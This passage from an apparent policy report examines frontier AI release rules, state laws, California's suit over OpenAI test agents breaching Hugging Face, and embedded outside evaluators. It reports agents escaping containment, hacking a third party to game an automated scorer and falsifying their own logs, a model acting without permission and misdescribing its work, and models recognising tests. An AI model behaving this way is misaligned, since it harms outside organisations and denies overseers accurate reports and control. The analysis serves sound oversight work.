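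Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model was dangerous could have forced a costly slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. Gallagher also quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told TIME that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

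Karnofsky makes a serious argument that people judging a test have a reason to see a good result if they know a bad one will halt the company, so a milder consequence might lead to more honest results. But separating the judges from the company would address the same problem and keep the gate. Anthropic instead kept the judges and weakened the consequence. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore the pause commitments.

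OpenAI's framework has allowed a similar retreat since April 2025. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that the rival has done so and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

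If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival released an equally capable model whose safeguards stopped 60%, OpenAI could relax its safeguards to 61% and still be more protective than the rival. The condition about overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but it becomes easier to meet once the rival's model is out, because anyone whom OpenAI's weaker safeguards let through could have used that model instead. If both companies had this rule, neither could drop below the other, but a rival without it could set the minimum for everyone.

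On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for shared capability thresholds, each of which developers could cross only after demonstrating adequate safeguards, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. The aim was to keep careful companies from being at a commercial disadvantage. The proposal responds to the same competitive pressure that Kaplan described, but it would bind competitors too.

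### The release that OpenAI stopped

Developers sometimes hold back a model despite competitive pressure. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after its own safety tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when it was unsafe to do so, and inaccurately described what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", a remark also reported in Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

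OpenAI had been trying to fix its earlier models' tendency to give up on difficult tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less often. But a model that is more persistent may also be less likely to stop and check whether it is allowed to do the task.

The decision shows that a developer can hold back its own product close to a planned launch. It is weaker evidence that the written framework works. The faults Jain described fall outside the three capabilities in the table, and OpenAI has not published a required score that the model missed. The company may have applied a sensible standard that isn't in the framework.

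Refusal was also easier than it might be at another time. GPT-6 Astra had come out only weeks before, so OpenAI was giving up an upgrade rather than its main product. OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. In the deterrence inequality, OpenAI had unusually little to gain from going ahead and faced an unusually large expected penalty.

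OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, still cited GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back. OpenAI does not appear to have released the model by early December.

### What the state laws enforce

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, makes these frameworks binding. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. The main duties apply to those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other subjects, how they assess catastrophic risks, work with outside parties and protect their models from theft. Kodama and Chen explain that a violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

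Under SB 53, no California official has to approve a framework or a model, and a developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, so a three-week delay like Google's in 2025 could now be a violation.

The law may also expose more problems. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If staff who manage risk report a violation of the law to the attorney general, the developer may not retaliate against them. Such reports could be important because outsiders can read a developer's framework but usually can't see whether the developer followed it.

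New York's RAISE Act requires more detail in developers' frameworks than California's law does, and it gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Kodama and Chen consider the two laws otherwise quite similar.

The requirement for detail addresses a weakness of SB 53, which gives developers a reason to promise less. For example, one company might promise to hold back any model that succeeds in more than 10 of 50 simulated attacks, while another promises to apply "appropriate" safeguards. If both release a model that succeeds in 15, the first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't, although it has been no more careful.

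Anthropic seems to have noticed this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much less detailed than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them. The Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary, so Anthropic could drop its pause pledge a few weeks later without changing the document that California enforces.

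Some people think California was right to let developers decide what their release rules say. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, argues that the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to define the best standards. Gallagher largely accepts this but objects to letting each company write its own standards. In American financial accounting, a specialist private body writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. A similar body for AI could update technical rules faster than a legislature, without leaving the wording to the companies that have to comply.

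Another weakness is that the fine alone is too small to make a developer delay a valuable model by even a day. Gallagher puts Anthropic's annual revenue at nearly $20 billion in early 2026, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. However, a court might find several violations in one release, and a public finding of guilt would do more damage than the fine.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break the law?

Days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53. The dispute is over one requirement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. When a model reaches High in cybersecurity, the company must have strong safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards protect against a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or sabotages the company's work.

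OpenAI was treating the model as High, but the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. The system card partly supports this claim. OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this would not prevent harm well enough to satisfy a safeguards report on internal deployment.

OpenAI answered that it didn't need those safeguards. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. Its spokesperson said the company was confident it had complied with SB 53, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s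 new AI safety law*.

The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the framework's column describing the risk, but the next column, which lists what OpenAI must do, has no such condition. Elsewhere, the framework calls for a misalignment report if a model reaches High in any category. OpenAI can argue that this sentence also depends on autonomy, because it appears in a table row about long-range autonomy.

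The appendix cited in the requirement is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. It lists claims a company can make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. One is that the model can't act autonomously, supported by test results. If a lack of autonomy cancelled the requirement, there would be little reason to list it as a way of meeting the requirement.

On the critics' reading, OpenAI had to show that the model lacked autonomy or else provide other safeguards, whereas on OpenAI's reading, it had no duty until it concluded that the model was autonomous. The difference matters because OpenAI conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes. It was also less cautious about autonomy than about hacking. It applied the cyber safeguards because it couldn't rule out High capability, but it treated a lack of evidence of autonomy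 as sufficient reason not to add safeguards.

However, the US government's testing centre saw the model make new discoveries after tens of hours of work on cyber tasks. These discoveries fall short of OpenAI's definition, which requires a model that can carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction, but they make that ability harder to rule out.

The critics have the better case on the wording alone. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Instead, OpenAI published its interpretation in the system card for the model that the rule might have affected.

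A stronger reading of the framework still might not prove a violation of SB 53. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, identifies itself as the company's framework under the California law. Its cyber tiers define High in nearly the same way but don't attach particular safeguards to it. If that document was already in force in February 2026, California might have had to enforce its general promise of "appropriate" safeguards rather than the disputed sentence. The timing of the alleged breach is also a problem for the claim, because the disputed sentence concerns use inside OpenAI, and releasing the model to the public would not itself have broken it.

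The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no enforcement action over the claim appears to have followed by early December. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that the office had announced plans to hire an AI expert and technical investigators, and a case like this would need them. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards. California did sue OpenAI in November, but over the Hugging Face attack, alleging a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

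## Models used inside the laboratory before release, and California's suit against OpenAI

The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a deployment gate at public release would never have applied to it. AI companies train and test models, often with safeguards removed, long before customers see them. Few rules cover internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it.

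### Why the danger starts before release

A gate at the point of sale can work for breast implants because an implant can't injure anyone while it sits in a warehouse. But an AI model can attack other people's computers during testing if it reaches the internet. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, compared this to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

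Some of the dangers exist even if the model never escapes. An employee could misuse a version that lacks safeguards, or an outsider could steal it. Developers also use their models to write code for later ones. A model that introduced small errors into this work could spoil safety research, and the errors would be hard to catch because researchers don't know the right answers in advance.

Developers have good reason to remove safeguards for some tests, because filters would hide what a model can do. The tests that inform a release decision can therefore be among the riskiest uses of a model.

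### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the research prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, took the test as agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools). Both lacked the safeguards that OpenAI includes in the versions its customers use.

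The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. On 8 July some reached the public internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They ran code on its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had missed several chances to prevent this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a cyber test whose agents were also using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, the day before agents got onto the internet again.

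Hugging Face detected and contained the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI says it began investigating after an alert on 19 July about agents attacking its internal systems, and that the investigation led it to Hugging Face on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. California's complaint instead says OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face.

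OpenAI then brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Agents joined even though they noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

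Agents also looked for ways to alter the logs of their own actions, and about 7% of the logs METR evaluated contained some falsified entries. The falsification was small in scale, but it is a problem for any gate that uses such logs as evidence.

METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR reported that nothing important to its conclusions was missing apart from the redactions it noted. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or how OpenAI had handled its own inquiry. For most of the missed warnings, the public has only OpenAI's account.

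### What California alleges

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

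OpenAI's technical report supports the allegation about missed signs, because the company concedes that some could have prompted an earlier response. It is harder to establish whether OpenAI acted "knowingly". The staff on call in June knew that agents were misbehaving, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board.

The complaint describes other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that held health information. It also says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are self-reported cases, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A loss of control could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page to the Hugging Face break-in, and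 outsiders can't judge the figure without a list of the cases.

The state says OpenAI has refused to provide such detail. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The state alleges that OpenAI has answered subpoenas only with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties.

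California makes two legal claims. First, it argues that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about its safety and letting agents enter other organisations' systems. Second, it argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms a community or a considerable number of people, and that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. OpenAI could answer that cyber tests have a lot of social value because they show which safeguards a model needs. That would justify the tests, but not necessarily weak containment.

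The state wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's testing, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 in total, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though the court could count violations differently. The order to change testing matters more. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the order would force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

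### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's title page cites these two laws but not SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers. Bonta's office does not appear to have explained why, but there are some likely reasons.

SB 53 provides for fines, whereas the older Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law let a judge order a company to change its behaviour. Under SB 53, the state would also have to prove that OpenAI broke a specific duty, such as following its published framework. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed how much room a framework can leave for argument about what it requires. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements wherever a company makes them, and nuisance law protects people who were never the company's customers.

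State attorneys general also have long experience with consumer protection law. A coalition of them had already told OpenAI that the incident may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

A claim under SB 53 would have allowed a larger fine, up to $1 million per violation, and would have been based on duties written for frontier models. SB 53 could still matter in the lawsuit, because violating another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

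SB 53's duty to report critical safety incidents might not have helped the state. The definition mostly concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody is known to have been hurt. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The falsified logs might meet that test, but lawyers could dispute it. Mackenzie Arnold, a legal researcher quoted in Transformer, said the incident didn't seem to qualify under SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois.

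### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general.

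The first point has some support. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that other developers have also disclosed breakouts, often weeks or months late. Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic too, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. But if OpenAI made misleading statements, an industry-wide problem would not excuse them. No court has yet tested the state's allegations or OpenAI's answer.

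### What existing rules ask about internal use

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", they must also review whether their safeguards are adequate. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical wording. This review is a small gate before internal deployment, but the developer conducts it and decides whether to proceed. It is also unclear whether a test counts as extensive use, even one as large as the July run, in which OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents.

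The largest developers must report on these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier version of the bill would have made the reports public, but legislators dropped that provision after companies objected. One AI science adviser reviews the reports. If a report is alarming, the most the adviser can do is alert the attorney general, according to Transformer. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, points out that the laws set no minimum quality for the safety practices that companies describe.

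From January 2028, Illinois will require outside auditors to check whether developers follow their own safety plans, but not whether those plans are adequate. China's review exempts models that a company uses only internally, and the EU's Code of Practice sets its main deadline at market launch.

The decision to withdraw an internal model mostly rests with its developer. OpenAI withdrew one in 2026 after the model ignored instructions and posted test results publicly. The company then improved the safeguards and put the model back into internal use. It disclosed the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

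### Moving the gate earlier

The proposed FRONTIER Act, the scheme in *Certified Safe* and OpenAI's shared capability thresholds could all extend some oversight to models before release, but the FRONTIER Act's verifiers could not block internal use.

After the attack, OpenAI adopted some checks of its own. It plans to test models it uses only internally, and to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training. Depending on how severe the misbehaviour was, crossing a threshold would require immediate containment, a fix during the run or a fix before the next run. OpenAI itself would decide whether a model had crossed a threshold.

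According to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents, including whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's fixes would work. A stricter rule could bar further training until the investigation is finished. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so requiring only a narrower first inquiry before training resumes might be more practical.

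A check before staff start using a model could come too late. The agents that first sought each other's help in May did so during training, and the research agents behind the July attack had trained while a message board was available. They may have learned some of the behaviour during that training, which is a reason to check models during large training runs.

But researchers need to run unfinished models, because nobody can fully test a model without running it, and studying misbehaviour requires models that misbehave. If a company produced a new version every day and each one needed a three-day review, the company would never catch up on its reviews.

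Reviews could instead take place each time the computing power used in training doubled. A run that grew from 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 operations would stop for review three times.

American drug law also lets companies test unapproved drugs on patients, but a company must first send the Food and Drug Administration its safety data and trial plan, then wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. At that stage the agency judges whether the trial is acceptably safe, not whether the drug is ready for sale. An equivalent review for AI could cover the test environment and the monitoring without requiring proof that the model was safe.

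Monitoring can alert staff without blocking a model's answers, so it need not distort a test of what the model can do. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI gives customers made models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. But those instructions might also lower the hacking ability that the test measures.

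An early gate needs both a check on the environment and a rule for stopping a test that goes wrong. With only the check, a reviewer might well have approved the repairs OpenAI had just made when it resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Such a rule would have made it much harder for the staff on call on 27 June to let the test continue.

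Enforcement would be difficult because only the developer's staff can see which models the company is training or testing. Hugging Face discovered the July attack because the agents broke into its servers. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's research, outsiders might never have learned of it unless the company or an employee told them.

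## Outside evaluators inside AI laboratories

In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a misbehaving test continue, and nobody from outside the company was there to object. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to give independent "embedded evaluators" internal access comparable to that of their own staff. The companies' terms differ a good deal, and neither has announced that an evaluator can stop a release.

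### Testing through an interface

Most outside evaluators still work remotely. The developer gives them access to a version of the model shortly before release, and they send it questions and tasks and study the answers. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4.

These tests are often rushed. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Dave Kasten of Palisade Research said that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests for biological risks, agreed to five business days with GPT-6 Astra and got four, so it cut down its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

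Even with more time, an evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't tell why it gave them, which is the main complaint in Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Bad behavior may also appear partway through training and then become hidden. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model can learn to leave a scheme out of its written reasoning, or to make it sound innocent, before anyone outside the laboratory sees the finished version.

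Evaluators who can only query a model through an interface also learn nothing about the company behind it. For example, they could not have discovered that OpenAI's test environment leaked by questioning GPT-5.6 Sol, no matter how many questions they asked.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model can detect from the wording of a test that it is being tested, without the special software that Volkswagen's cars needed. This ability is called evaluation awareness.

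Researchers can measure how often a model recognizes that it is being tested by counting how often it mentions a test in the reasoning it writes before answering. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* describes a 2025 experiment built on 12 emails. Some were about a company's plan to replace the model with one that had no ethical framework, and others revealed that the user was having an affair, which gave the model material for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 wrote that the situation looked like a test, and did so again after the researchers changed all the names. It stopped mentioning a test only after they mixed in ordinary emails, such as IT tickets, and made the incriminating ones subtler.

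The better disguise may have fooled the model, or the model may have still suspected a test without writing that down. This method can't distinguish between the two. Scale could not measure two other models because their reasoning was hidden.

Another method is to ask the model whether it is being tested. According to Scale, Anthropic told its model to consider this before acting, and in 65% of cases the model concluded that it was being tested. That figure may be too high, because raising the question suggests to the model that it might be in a test.

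Training can make models more likely to write that they are being evaluated. Charnock and colleagues cite measurements from the training of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025. The rate at which o3 wrote this rose from 2% to over 20% during a stage meant to improve its abilities.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 10% of the tasks it classifies as real and in 1% of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly identifies one test in five, evaluators will see it misbehave in 8.2% of tests (0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1%). If it identifies nine in ten, they will see it misbehave in 1.9%. The model would look more than four times safer, even though its behaviour with customers had not changed.

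Researchers disagree about how much this undermines today's tests. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings that models treat as unobserved. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there was pretty strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks to serve a long-term goal. Both could be right, since a model can cheat on a task without having a long-term goal.

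Embedded evaluators can partly get around the problem by reading records of real work a model has done for the company's own staff, which was not staged as a test, and by testing versions of the model saved during training.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic tried embedding an outside evaluator on a small scale in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents. The employee found, among other flaws, that the system was not monitoring subagents, which an agent starts to do part of its work. An outside test of the model would have missed this flaw because it was in Anthropic's monitoring.

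On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside reviewers ongoing access, with desks, company laptops and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise the same day. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight* cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

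Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what was removed.

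Anthropic plans three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier will get less information but, like METR, may publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

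Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and Accenture's role seems harder to reconcile with this standard. NPR reports that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. An unfavourable report from Faculty could hurt the sales Accenture is trying to make.

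### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether trained models behave as intended. Goodfire's role sounds more like consulting than independent evaluation. It will study how models work internally during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

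METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

Apollo Research has published the most detailed terms, which *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and write two public reports. The team will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers, that hard tests don't provoke models to do so, that models haven't tried to do so during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

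OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence that supports a conclusion, but it may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees tell the evaluators. Apollo can't publish information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the monitor's logs. If the logs no longer exist, Apollo has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

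This rule has some justification, because employees can be mistaken and a casual remark is poor evidence for a public accusation. But a company is least likely to write down the decisions that would embarrass it, so conversation may be the only source for some of the most important findings.

### Altman's pledge of employee-like access

Several researchers have said that these agreements fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. The two best-documented arrangements compare as follows.

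| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Amodei promised ongoing access | Four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved in advance; with others, Apollo must first involve OpenAI |
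| Publication | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Redactions, plus the attestation rule |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly. Korbak knew first-hand how OpenAI had worked with outsiders, though he may have a grievance over his dismissal.

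OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

The critics are right about the pledge. Most people wouldn't say that someone has an employee's access if they need permission to talk to most colleagues, can't read the company's messages and leave after four months. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI's announcement cited the company's commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's pledge.

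But the November terms are better than the ones OpenAI offered in the summer. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's monitoring, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI had the researchers accompanied on site and that their company devices never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't disclose the summary's redactions, which Apollo will be able to do under the November terms.

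Evaluators may learn more by spending four months on one question, such as whether models secretly work against their developers, than by spending the same time reviewing the whole company. The risk is that readers will take a clean report on that question as approval of everything else.

### What an evaluator can do about a bad result

An embedded evaluator who finds a serious danger can tell the company and, subject to the redaction rules, the public. None of the terms that Anthropic, OpenAI or the evaluators have announced lets an evaluator delay or block a release. These arrangements are therefore not deployment gates, though they could improve the evidence a company uses to decide whether to release a model.

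UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compares its approach to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. But bank examiners work for a government that can punish the bank. American meat inspection is stricter still, because a slaughterhouse can't operate unless a federal inspector is present. Anthropic could keep training and releasing models if METR's six employees left.

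Charnock and colleagues say an evaluator could take a serious concern to a senior employee responsible for safety, an oversight body such as the company's board, or a government agency. They recommend that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly and that the developer publish a plan for responding. Only the government agency could have the power to overrule the company, and they reserve that route for when other safeguards have failed.

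One argument against giving a private evaluator a veto is that a nonprofit with a handful of people on site would come under enormous pressure if it could hold up a product worth billions of dollars. Another is that nobody elected it. A company could still bind itself without granting a veto, for instance by promising not to release a model until its board had answered the evaluator's objections in writing.

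Publication may also come too late to affect a model's release. If Apollo found in its second month that a model was deceiving its developers, OpenAI could release that model before the report came out.

### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to monitor what their AI systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices. The accord also calls for internal teams to deal with the risks they find and for an independent board committee to oversee the findings and the response.

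The accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the outside assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but she is right about the omissions. One signatory could admit METR and another could hire a consultancy that had helped design the safeguards it was checking, and both would have kept the pledge.

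On 3 December, administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA lists from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for keeping its models from accessing other systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards in place for those controls and "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet to review its compliance.

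Each company's own board committee will therefore review whether the company has kept its promises. Outside directors can be tough, but they owe their duties to the company and learn much of what they know from its managers. The White House can call the companies back to a meeting, as it did in December. CNA's account of the statement mentions no penalty for missing a date and no duty to publish the board's conclusions.

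The dates are also close together. An auditor who started on 31 December would have a month before the board met, enough time to read policies and interview a few people but hardly enough to find out whether staff follow the policies. Boards may therefore have little outside evidence to consider in their first reviews.

### Yearly audits in Illinois

Unlike the accord, the Illinois law SB 315 is compulsory. From 2028, it requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance with its requirements on safety frameworks. One of these requirements is to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

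A developer could satisfy that part with a vague description, which is already a weakness of California's SB 53. The audit is also yearly, but developers release models every few months. If a company skipped a promised test in February, the auditor might not find out until the following winter, after the model had been replaced. Still, a company has a reason to run the test if it knows an auditor will ask for the results.

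California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. New York City has no such register for its hiring audits. A register would make it easier to see who conducts audits, but it would raise standards only if someone could remove careless auditors from it. Brundage and colleagues want a national "auditor of auditors" with that power, modelled on the body that oversees American accounting firms.

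### Four levels of assurance

An "audit" can mean a week of questioning a chatbot or several years of work inside a company. To distinguish such audits, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What the audit could still miss | Cost |
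|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | The model through an interface, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
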